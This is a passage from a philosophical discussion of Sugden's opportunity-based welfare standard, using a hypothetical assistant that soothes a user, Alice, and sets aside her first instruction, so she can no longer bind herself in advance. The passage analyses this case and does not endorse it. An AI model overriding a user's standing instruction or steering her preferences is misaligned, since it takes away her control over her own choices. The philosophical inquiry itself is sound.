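We could extend the standard to include opportunities to control how one's preferences develop. Alice would need to be able to find out what the assistant had done, switch to one that didn't soothe her, and bind herself in advance. An inspector could check for all three without asking what she wants. By this extended standard, the assistant did deprive Alice of an opportunity when it set aside her first instruction, because she could no longer bind herself. But binding herself would leave her fewer options at dinner. Somebody has to decide whether being able to bind herself matters more than having those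 options, and asking Alice would mean relying again on preferences, which Sugden hoped to do without.
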